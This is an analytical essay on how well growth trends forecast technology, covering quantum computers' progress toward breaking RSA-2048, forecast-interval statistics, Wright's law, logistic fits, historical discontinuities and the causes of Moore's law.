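With a gate error of 0.1 per cent, the bracket is 4 × 15.5 + 1 = 63, so each logical qubit takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. With a gate error of 0.5 per cent, it takes about 47,000. The index can be a fraction, so it also covers machines too small for even one logical qubit.

An index of 1 stood for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, the ability to keep computing reliably despite errors. Breaking RSA-2048 required an index of 4,100, because a known version of Shor's algorithm needed 4,098 logical qubits. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, reaching that index would take about 16 million physical qubits.

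### Two lines through a few records

The forecast uses data on 39 superconducting devices from 2007 to 2020. Its sources include papers and company announcements, one of which was Rigetti's premature announcement of a 128-qubit chip.

Sevilla and Riedel could not fit the index directly, because only 12 machines had errors low enough for it to be defined. They also had too little data to use Farmer and Lafond's forecasting model. Instead, they made one record series for qubit count and another for gate error, and fitted a log-linear trend to each. They then put the two extrapolated values for each date into the formula.

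To estimate the uncertainty, Sevilla and Riedel drew 1,000 random samples of 39 devices from the data, allowing repeats within each sample, and refitted both lines to each one. The typical sample contained only 11 records for the number of qubits and six for the gate error. The table shows when the index reaches each milestone.

| Milestone | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
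| Fault tolerance (index of 1) | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| RSA-2048 (index of 4,100) | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

The abstract puts the chance of fault tolerance before 2026 at less than 5 per cent, but the summary at the end of the paper gives the year as 2024. The main results support 2026, so 2024 may be left over from an earlier draft. Both passages put the chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 at less than 5 per cent.

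Sevilla and Riedel regarded these dates as optimistic. Their forecast did not require a single machine to have both the best qubit count and the best gate error, even though they found that machines with more qubits tended to have higher errors across all types of hardware. They also assumed that both trends would stay exponential, which they doubted for gate errors. They therefore presented the forecast as a soft upper limit on the speed of progress, and said it did not exactly match their own beliefs.

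Using only data from 2014 onwards, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, made the forecast dates substantially earlier, especially at the fast end of the range. Progress may have sped up, or the shorter series may be noisier. Fitting all the devices instead of only the records gave much later dates. Sevilla and Riedel said that this sensitivity to the choice of data reduced their confidence in the main model.

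Sevilla and Riedel also tested the method on past data by fitting it to data up to 2015, 2016, 2017 or 2018 and forecasting the index for each later year up to 2019. They report that the actual value fell outside the 90 per cent range in one of the ten forecasts, as expected of a well-calibrated model.

The ten tests are weak support for a forecast of 2039 or 2050. They cover only four different years, and none extends more than four years ahead. Some of the ranges are also so wide that the actual value was likely to fall inside them. The forecast for 2019, based on five devices from data up to 2015, runs from 0.0000004 to 0.16, a factor of about 400,000.

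### The index in late 2026

Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. The version Google used for error correction has an average two-qubit gate error of 0.33 per cent. At that error rate, the formula requires about 18,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, so this version scores 0.006. A second Willow chip, which Google used for random circuit sampling, has an error rate of about 0.15 per cent and scores 0.018.

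Both are far below 1, and the first is slightly below the 2019 record of 0.0063 in the paper's validation table. That comparison is probably unfair to Willow, because its figure is an average over a whole chip, while researchers often reported their best results. But the comparison shows how strongly the index depends on the error rate used to calculate it.

Scoring the forecast by its own method requires combining the best values from separate devices. IBM's Condor holds the record for superconducting qubits in a general-purpose machine, with 1,121, and the best gates have error rates of about 0.1 per cent. Together, these values give an index of 1,121/3,969, or 0.28.

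That is close to the forecast. The index's median path rises from 1 in early 2030 to 4,100 in early 2050, doubling every 20 months on average. Extending that rate back to the end of 2026 gives 0.27. The formula makes the index grow faster at first, so the actual median for 2026 should be somewhat lower, which would put the hardware slightly ahead of the forecast.

However, the number of qubits has not risen since Condor in 2023, so the index will fall behind the forecast unless someone builds a larger chip or greatly reduces gate errors. At a gate error of 0.1 per cent, the index would reach 1, the threshold for fault tolerance, with about 4,000 qubits. If IBM had built the machine of that size it once planned, the index would have reached the threshold regardless of that machine's own gate errors, because the gate error used in the index comes from a different device.

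### Error correction arrived early

Google reached an important milestone in error correction while the index was still far below 1. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports that a distance-5 code narrowly outperformed the average distance-3 code on a 72-qubit chip. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports a clear improvement from distance 3 to 5 to 7 on Willow.

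The largest code used 101 qubits to store one logical qubit. According to *An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025), its error rate was 0.143 per cent per correction cycle, and each step up in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

Willow scores low because the index requires an error rate of 10^−18, about a million billion times lower than Willow achieved. At a required rate of 10^−3, the same formula gives only 90 physical qubits per logical qubit, and Willow scores 1.2, which agrees well with the single logical qubit that Google built.

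The formula also agrees with Willow at the strict requirement. If every further step in distance cut the error by a factor of 2.14, Willow's code would need 46 more steps to reach 10^−18. It would then have a distance of 99 and use about 19,600 physical qubits in Google's more compact layout, compared with the formula's 18,000.

Sevilla and Riedel wrote that their results depended only weakly on the required error rate. This is reasonable for RSA-2048, which needs very reliable qubits, but wrong for the earlier milestone. If the required error rate is 10^−6 and the gate error is 0.1 per cent, a logical qubit takes 225 physical qubits instead of 3,969, and the combined records already give an index of 5.

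Whether the forecast for fault tolerance failed depends on how the milestone is defined. The index had not reached 1 by 2026, so on the formal definition the forecast is still on course. But the paper also describes the milestone as proof-of-concept error correction, which Google achieved in August 2024. The abstract gave the milestone a less than 5 per cent chance of being reached before 2026. One such surprise does not refute a probabilistic forecast, but it suggests that the formal definition was too strict for an early milestone.

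Willow's result also demonstrated only a quantum memory, which stores a logical qubit. Fault-tolerant computing needs gates between logical qubits as well. In *Beyond NISQ* (2025), the physicist John Preskill still listed logical two-qubit gates with much lower error rates than physical ones among the things he hoped to see.

Researchers have since tested some of these parts on superconducting chips, including lattice surgery, which performs operations on two logical qubits by temporarily joining their patches of physical qubits. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reports entangling two distance-3 logical qubits this way and running a small algorithm on them. The experiment did not test whether larger codes make the operations more accurate, as fault tolerance requires.

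Some gates are hard to perform with the surface code alone and also need magic states, which are specially prepared qubits. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) reduced the error of these states 40-fold, to about 1 in 10,000, by discarding 92 per cent of attempts. Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048 assumes a magic-state error of 1 in 10 million at the corresponding stage, a thousand times lower.

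Google's superconducting chips are no longer the only ones on which larger error-correcting codes have worked better. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that increasing the surface code's distance lowered the logical error on an IBM Nighthawk processor that customers can use over the internet.

Rare bursts of errors could stop the improvement from continuing as the formula assumes. A burst affects many qubits at once, so a code designed for scattered errors may fail to correct it. *Beyond NISQ* reports that bursts hit Willow about once an hour, compared with once every ten seconds on earlier chips. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) found that bursts from ionizing radiation kept Willow's error from falling below about 3 in 100 million over 60 cycles in one kind of test. A machine for breaking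 RSA-2048 would have thousands of times as many qubits as Willow and run for hours or days, so it would need much better protection from bursts.

### How the target moved

The forecast keeps the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 fixed at 4,100 logical qubits until 2058. But better algorithms and error-correcting codes had already cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed from about a billion in 2010 to a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026).

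Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, a gate error rate of 0.1 per cent and a correction cycle of one microsecond. Their estimate is close to the 16 million qubits that the index implies at the same error rate, so the 2020 forecast started from a reasonable target.

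Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, made the same hardware assumptions and estimated a requirement of 897,864 physical qubits. The largest saving came from the arithmetic. The earlier design stored whole 2,048-bit numbers in qubits and needed about 6,200 logical qubits. The new one calculates remainders for thousands of 21-bit prime numbers, one prime at a time, and adds them to a running total, keeping only the total's leading 33 bits. The total is slightly wrong but accurate enough to find the period, and this method needs only about 1,400 logical qubits.

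Most of these 1,400 logical qubits are idle at any moment. Gidney stores 1,280 of them in a denser code that takes 430 physical qubits each, compared with 1,352 for a logical qubit in active use. Magic state cultivation also takes up less of the chip than older methods of preparing magic states.

The attack takes five days on the smaller machine, compared with eight hours on the 2019 design. The smaller machine performs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit gates that do most of the arithmetic, while the 2019 design performs about 3 billion. Each run takes 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs.

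Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits another tenfold without changing the assumptions about hardware. Within a year, other researchers changed those assumptions in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), which keeps the gate error of 0.1 per cent but replaces the surface code with quantum LDPC codes. These codes pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones, so fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in a month. But the codes need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a flat chip.

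The lowest estimate comes from the French company Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits. These superconducting qubits are designed to make accidental flips between 0 and 1 extremely rare, so most of the error correction can target phase errors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe et al., 2026) estimates that about 23,000 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in just over three days. This assumes no flips, which in practice means that a qubit goes about 100 years without one. If flips happen about once an hour, the requirement rises to about 45,000 qubits.

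| Estimate | Main hardware assumption | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Neighbouring connections, 0.1% error | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | The same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Distant connections, 0.1% error | Under 100,000 | A month |
| | | 139,000 | A week |
| | | 400,000 | A day |
| Londe and colleagues | Cat qubits without flips | 23,000 | 3 days |

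Lower estimates of the qubits needed have narrowed the gap about as much as larger chips have. In 2019 Google's Sycamore chip had 53 qubits, about 380,000 times fewer than the attack was then estimated to need. Condor has about 800 times fewer than Gidney's 2025 estimate. Between the two comparisons, the number of qubits on a chip grew by a factor of 21 and the estimated requirement fell by a factor of 22. The 2026 estimates reduce the requirement further but depend on hardware that is less well tested.

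All these figures describe ideal machines. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit grid has no defective qubits. A real chip that size would have some, and working around them takes extra qubits.

The lower resource requirements make the 2020 forecast too cautious. At a gate error of 0.1 per cent, Gidney's machine has an index of 226 and a machine with 100,000 qubits has an index of 25, both well below 4,100. Assuming steady exponential growth between the paper's two milestones, the median path reaches 226 in about 2043 and 25 in late 2037. The fast path, which had a 5 per cent chance, reaches them in about 2035 and 2031. These dates are rough, but they show that the forecast date for RSA-2048 could be more than ten years too late even if the hardware trend holds exactly.

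Shaw, an analyst at the consultancy GQI, argues that elliptic-curve encryption with 256-bit keys, which also protects much of the internet, will become vulnerable considerably earlier than RSA-2048. Londe and colleagues estimate that breaking one such key would take at most 30,000 cat qubits and an hour. Breaking RSA-2048 would take slightly fewer qubits but far more time.

### Expert surveys

Experts surveyed in 2019 expected a machine able to break RSA-2048 sooner than Sevilla and Riedel did. Their paper cites the survey, in which 22.7 per cent of respondents thought such a machine was likely or highly likely by 2030, and half thought the same for 2035. Sevilla and Riedel's model gave a probability of less than 5 per cent for both dates.

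Later estimates in the same survey series are higher. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, found an average probability of 19 to 34 per cent that such a machine would exist within ten years, based on the lower and upper ends of the ranges that respondents chose. The upper figure was 31 per cent in 2023.

In the latest edition, from March 2026, the range is 28 to 49 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* reports that about half the respondents put the probability at roughly 50 per cent or higher.

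These averages warrant some caution because only 26 experts answered the latest survey, reported in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Mosca also heads a company that works on security against quantum computers, and people who work on quantum computing may be more optimistic about it than outsiders.

Even so, the survey agrees fairly well with the old hardware trend once the number of qubits needed is updated. If the attack needs 100,000 qubits, the trend gives a 5 per cent chance that it will be possible by about 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by late 2037. The chance by early 2036 would therefore be between the two, probably nearer 50 per cent, compared with the experts' range of 28 to 49 per cent. Much of the original disagreement came from assuming that the number of qubits needed would stay constant.

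Gidney supports NIST's draft plan to discourage vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048 by 2030, but would rather security did not depend on progress being slow.

### Company roadmaps

IBM's plans are more modest than the optimistic survey answers for 2030. IBM (2026) confirmed in August that Starling, its planned machine with 200 logical qubits, was still due in 2029. Gidney's attack needs seven times as many logical qubits and about 700 million Toffoli gates per run, so Starling would fall short by a factor of at least seven in both qubits and gates.

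IBM's 2025 roadmap also included a successor called Blue Jay, planned for 2033 or later and designed to run a billion gates on 2,000 logical qubits. That is close to what Gidney's attack requires, though a Toffoli gate can count as several of IBM's gates. If such a machine were built in the mid-2030s, it would arrive before the date to which Sevilla and Riedel gave RSA-2048 a 95 per cent chance of surviving.

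The number of physical qubits will not get much closer to these targets for some time. In 2027, IBM now plans to link two processors of just over 500 qubits each, instead of nine smaller ones (Holwerda 2026, *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*). Together they would have about as many qubits as Condor had in 2023.

IonQ's 2025 roadmap was much more ambitious, with a target of two million physical qubits in 2030. Its trapped ions have low gate errors but slow error-correction cycles. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that a million ions could break RSA-2048 in less than three months, given an error rate of 0.01 per cent and a typical cycle of a millisecond, so IonQ's planned machine would be large enough. But going from the 98 ions of Quantinuum's Helios to two million by the end of 2030 would take 14 doublings in four years, or one every three and a half months.

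## How far a trend fitted to a few points can be trusted

Sevilla and Riedel used 13 years of data to forecast 30 years ahead, and several other growth laws rest on even shorter records. A line fitted to only a few points still yields a forecast, but it is harder to work out how wide the range around that forecast should be. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this width and tested it on thousands of past forecasts.

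### Random steps around a steady rate

A log-linear fit treats each measurement as a point on a steady trend plus a temporary error. If one chip is unusually fast, the next should fall back towards the line. Farmer and Lafond instead assume that each advance builds on the last. In their model, the logarithm y of the quantity changes in every period by a constant amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

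y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A lucky year raises all later values, because progress continues from the new level. The forecast therefore starts from the latest measurement rather than the fitted line, and adds the average past step for each period ahead. That average depends only on the first and last measurements, so an unusual first measurement can distort it badly.

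The variance of the forecast error, which is the average of its square, is

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the spread (standard deviation) of the steps, τ is the number of steps ahead and m is the number of past steps.

The τ in the bracket comes from future shocks, since each step adds one and the variances of independent shocks add up. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. Estimating the drift by averaging m past steps typically gives an error of K/√m. This error recurs at each of the τ future steps, so it grows to τK/√m.

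Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the forecast variance when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, the drift error contributes more. For a 30-year forecast from 13 years of data, the shock term, τ, is 30 and the drift term, τ²/m, is 69. Sevilla and Riedel left future shocks out of their ranges because the scatter around their fitted lines seemed negligible. If progress is a random walk, those shocks make up about 30 per cent of the variance.

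K is an estimate, and a poor one when there are few steps, so Farmer and Lafond calculate the range from Student's t distribution, which is wider than the usual bell curve when the sample is small.

### Tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For each year in each record, they estimated the drift and spread from only the six years of data up to that point, then forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast error by the estimated spread so that they could pool errors from a steady technology like beer brewing with those from an erratic one like DNA sequencing.

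The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond could explain this by letting each step include 63 per cent of the previous year's shock. Good years then tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones, so shocks cancel less often. With θ for the share carried over, the bracket in the formula becomes approximately

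[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

With θ at 0.63, the model matched the errors well at almost all of the 20 horizons, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit them. Estimating θ separately for each technology gave an average of only 0.25, which their tests rejected, so the higher value may partly make up for other faults in the model.

The forecasts improved with more past data, up to 36 years of it, though only five technologies had records that long. This is good evidence that rates of improvement are fairly stable, since old data would otherwise have been misleading.

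The tests probably make extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond selected improving technologies using the whole record, including the years they then forecast. This could exclude a technology that improved for a while and then got worse. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they excluded. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

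They also found that technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. The spread of the yearly changes was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. This suggests that forecasts from growth laws in computing are especially uncertain, because those laws describe some of the fastest improvement on record.

### The interval for Dally's seven chips

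The seven Nvidia chips behind Huang's law, which give six steps from one chip to the next, show how wide the range can be. In natural logarithms, where 0.69 is a doubling, the steps average 1.15 with a spread of 0.47. A typical new chip was therefore 3.2 times as fast as the one before, but speedups from two to five times were normal.

For a forecast three chips ahead, τ is 3 and m is 6, so the bracket is 3 + 9/6, or 4.5. The typical error is 0.47 × √4.5, or 0.99. With only six steps, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.57 typical errors in each direction, which is a factor of nearly 13. The central forecast is a chip 32 times as fast as the H100, the last in the series, and the interval runs from about 2.5 to 400 times as fast.

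More data would narrow the interval, but even if the drift and spread were known exactly, it would still run from 6.5 to about 160 times, because future steps would vary.

The calculation is a considerable simplification because it treats every gap between chips as one step, though the gaps range from one to three years. The next table shows how other reasonable assumptions change the result. Three average gaps add up to five years, so the forecasts in all four rows extend about equally far ahead.

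| Assumption | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks for each chip | 32 times | 2.5 to 400 |
| Correlated shocks for each chip (θ = 0.63) | 32 times | 1.3 to 760 |
| Independent shocks for each year | 32 times | 0.3 to 3,300 |
| Straight line with temporary errors | 50 times | 3 to 870 |

The yearly version is so wide because the gains look much more erratic once we account for the gaps, with the smallest gain, for example, coming in the longest gap. The yearly spread is 0.66, not far above the 0.55 that Farmer and Lafond's rule gives for a technology improving this fast. The row for correlated shocks is only a rough guide, since the formula works well only with more than about 15 steps. Dally's six steps show no sign of such correlation, but they are too few to rule it out.

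The lowest figure in the table is not a realistic forecast, because nobody expects Nvidia's best chip of 2027 to be slower than the H100. But that expectation comes from knowledge of Nvidia's products and plans, and the seven data points alone don't rule the figure out.

Longer records give much narrower forecast intervals. Farmer and Lafond's transistor cost data cover 38 years, with a yearly spread of 0.24. Assuming independent shocks, the same formula gives a five-year interval that extends by a factor of only about three in each direction.

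The chips released since the H100 are consistent with the forecast. For the second chip after the H100, the central forecast is a tenfold gain, with an interval of 1.4 to 71 times. That chip is Nvidia's Rubin, and its highest rating is 12.5 times the H100's. But Rubin's 16-bit speed per die is only twice the H100's, and that gain also falls inside the interval, which is too wide to distinguish rapid growth from slow growth.

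Moore's forecast for 1975 looks lucky by this standard, because the yearly version of the formula, applied to his five points, gives an interval of about 2,700 to 950,000 components.

### Improvement with time or with production

All these calculations assume that technology improves with time, whereas Wright's law relates improvement to production. In a 1936 study of aircraft, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of each unit fell by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubled. One explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things, in which case improvement would slow down if sales did.

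*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) also made forecasts from past data, comparing the two rules and four others on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but the generalized form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, was close behind. The gap between them widened somewhat at long horizons. A rule that combined time and production fitted the past well, but with so few data points, its extra parameter mostly fitted noise. It forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

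The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t leaves

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost also falls by 20 per cent every two years. Data of this kind can't show whether time or production is responsible.

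Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) later tested the two laws on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and also found that they forecast about equally well. This is slightly disappointing for Wright's law, because the test used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict too. Lafond and colleagues conclude that the time-based rule is just as good for a forecast that assumes business as usual, while Wright's law is more useful for asking what a policy of building more would achieve. That use requires production to actually cause the fall in cost, but the effect could run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

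AI chip production has not grown steadily, which should make it easier to test Wright's law. Spending on AI chips surged in the year to early 2024, but Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar barely changed. Under Wright's law, it should have risen more. This is weak evidence against the law, because that year fell between two chip generations and Epoch AI gives most chips one fixed price, so its series could hardly have shown costs falling through experience.

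Applying Wright's law to a new technology also requires deciding what counts as the same product. *The structure of technological learning* shows that cost projections for devices that split water to make hydrogen can differ greatly even with the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one design, or in one region, also lowers costs for others. The same choice arises with qubits, because experience with superconducting circuits may help little with trapped ions.

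### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Exponential growth has to stop eventually, so it is tempting to fit a curve that levels off and read the limit from it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this rarely works. The standard curve of this kind, the logistic, grows at a rate of

k(1 − y/L),

where k is the initial growth rate, y is the current level and L is the ceiling. When y is 1 per cent of L, growth is 99 per cent of its initial rate. If the ceiling were twice as high, it would be 99.5 per cent. No real hardware data are accurate enough to show such a difference, so early measurements reveal k but say almost nothing about L.

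Other levelling curves are even harder to forecast. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is perfectly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, nobody could tell from the data where the ceiling is, even with unlimited, noise-free measurements. Fitting a logistic curve would still produce a precise-looking estimate, because the formula fixes the shape of the slowdown.

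Fitted curves also tend to put the turning point, where growth begins to slow, close to the date of the forecast. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated turning point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Similarly, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A study published in July 2020 forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that logistic fits are often biased towards a low ceiling.

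The research group METR measures the abilities of AI models by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found a turning point in June 2025. METR's own logistic fit had put the turning point far in the future. The paper's fit minimized errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm, which gives the newest models much more influence.

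A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the fit implied a ceiling of a few hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, far above that ceiling. METR was using new and harder tasks by then, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and did not mean it as a rigorous forecast.

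Growth in most technologies does level off, and none of this makes endless exponential growth more likely. But estimating when it will level off requires knowing what limits the technology, such as the size of atoms or the heat a chip can give off.

### Biases that no interval covers

A prediction interval allows for random scatter in the data but not for how people choose the data, which is especially likely to distort growth laws.

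People name a law when its early data look striking, which is partly luck. Suppose that 20 technologies all improve 2.2-fold per generation on average, with as much scatter as Dally's chips. After six generations, the fastest of the 20 would typically appear to improve 3.2-fold per generation. Someone who named a law after it and left the other 19 out of their report would forecast a 32-fold gain over the next three generations, when the true average is 11-fold.

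The named laws fit this pattern. The growth described by Moore's original yearly doubling, Rose's law and Schoelkopf's law slowed after a fast start. Engineers also make the easiest improvements first, so selection can't be the whole explanation, and the data don't show how much each effect contributed.

The choice of starting year can matter nearly as much. Dropping the first of Dally's chips, so that the trend starts in 2015, raises the growth rate from one doubling a year to one every nine months. Over ten years, that turns a 1,000-fold gain into a 9,000-fold one. There may be good reasons for a later start, as there were for the 2014 start that Sevilla and Riedel also tried. But if an analyst tries several starting years and reports only one, the interval around the fitted line doesn't include the uncertainty from that choice.

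Record series also improve even without progress. If 39 devices of unchanging quality appear in random order, the second has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of setting a record, and so on. On average there will be about four records, each better than the last. Sevilla and Riedel had 39 devices, and their typical resampled data set contained six records for gate error. Other evidence shows that gate errors have fallen, but some of the slope in a series like this is likely due to chance.

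They sensibly used only records, because many papers describe devices that were never meant to have the most qubits or the lowest errors, and including them would show typical results rather than the best the field can do. But this leaves a much smaller sample, in which each step can only be an improvement. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that steps can go either way, so it doesn't strictly apply.

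Changing the measure can create a trend or hide one, as with the switch from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic in Dally's series. Farmer and Lafond describe the lack of constant units as a problem throughout technological forecasting. A television from the end of their record counts the same as one from the start, though it is a much better product.

Even with a single measure, the shape of the growth depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that telling whether AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. Quantum volume illustrates the problem because it turns steady gains of a few qubits a year into exponential growth.

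### Extrapolation compared with expert judgement

Despite these faults, evidence from energy suggests that extrapolation can work better than asking people who know the technology. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts, and others from models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often.

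Experts also tend to be too sure of themselves. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for costs in 2030 than the models did. Farmer and Lafond cite a worse case, in which forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Many experts have a stake in the technology they assess, and they may share the same mistaken assumptions.

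Extrapolation did better in that comparison, but not well. Every method underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, probably because government policies and growing markets had changed the whole energy sector. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at long horizons, so no simple correction works for every trend.

Experts may do better when asked about what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customized. Researchers then use the history of similar technologies to estimate how fast the design's cost will fall. In a check on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of actual costs. The method could be useful for quantum computers, which have too little history for a reliable trend of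 their own.

Experts can also allow for changes that a trend leaves out, such as the better algorithms that Sevilla and Riedel's hardware trend for RSA-2048 did not include. The energy results therefore support starting with an extrapolation, but they don't justify ignoring a known change that is absent from the past data.

### How often trends jump

A trend can also fail because of a sudden breakthrough. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such cases in 38 historical trends, including the heights of buildings, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

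Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 per cent) contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. Because the trends cover long periods, the average rate is only about one such jump per trend every thousand years. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for ordinary trends should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count with a looser definition, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

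We can infer little from this low rate of large jumps about the smaller surprises that matter for chips and qubits. If a quantity doubles every two years, a century of progress multiplies it by about a million billion, so hardly any breakthrough could count as a 100-year jump. A sudden tenfold gain would make most five-year forecasts of chip speed badly wrong, yet it equals less than seven years of progress at that rate, below even AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten.

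A lasting change in the rate of progress can cause larger forecast errors than a single jump. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. That year, a new ceramic raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

Some jumps in one trend can be predicted from another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. Long-range missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted. Similarly, the quality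 of logical qubits can rise suddenly once physical qubits are good enough.

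## Why Moore's law lasted, and whether the newer laws have the same causes

Someone who knows what keeps a trend going can watch for signs of change that may not appear in past data. Historians and economists credit Moore's law mainly to a component that engineers could shrink repeatedly, sales that paid for the next generation of chips, pressure to keep to a common schedule, and a growing research effort. Some of these causes also apply to AI chips, but few apply to quantum computers.

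### One component, shrunk repeatedly

*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) describes chipmaking as a "virtual shrinking machine". Manufacturers use light to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each new generation of equipment made the narrowest printable line about 30 per cent narrower, so the same wafer could hold twice as many transistors.

The effect on cost follows from a simple identity:

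cost per transistor = (processing cost / area of good silicon) × (area / transistor).

Each new generation made an area of silicon more expensive to process, but manufacturers occasionally switched to larger wafers, which brought the cost down again. Over the long run, the processing cost per unit area rose only slightly, while the area per transistor halved with every generation. Until the mid-1990s a generation lasted about three years, which by Flamm's reckoning made transistors 21 per cent cheaper each year. When generations shortened to two years, the annual fall increased to almost 30 per cent.

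The identity also helps explain why Moore's law weakened first on cost. Manufacturers last moved to larger wafers around 2002. Intel expected even larger wafers to arrive with its 22 nm process, but introduced that process in 2012 without them. Intel's figures also imply that the area per transistor shrank by only 38 per cent per generation, because the wiring between transistors had become more complicated.

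### Sales and Rock's law

Better chips brought in the money to develop the next ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Advancing Semiconductor Research Report* (2022) calls this a "virtuous cycle" and puts the American industry's research spending at $50 billion in 2021. For decades, new kinds of customer kept the cycle going. Ezratty notes that the share of American households with a computer rose from 2.8 per cent in 1980 to 93 per cent in 2023, and smartphones then widened the market. Flamm adds that cheaper computers made the next chips cheaper to design.

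Sales had to grow because factories kept getting more expensive. Rock's law, named after the Intel board member Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises 19 per cent a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). A company whose sales grew more slowly had to spend a rising share of its income on each new factory, and most such companies eventually stopped building them. Companies such as Nvidia now only design chips, while specialist manufacturers such as TSMC keep their equipment in use by producing chips for many customers. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on factories and equipment.

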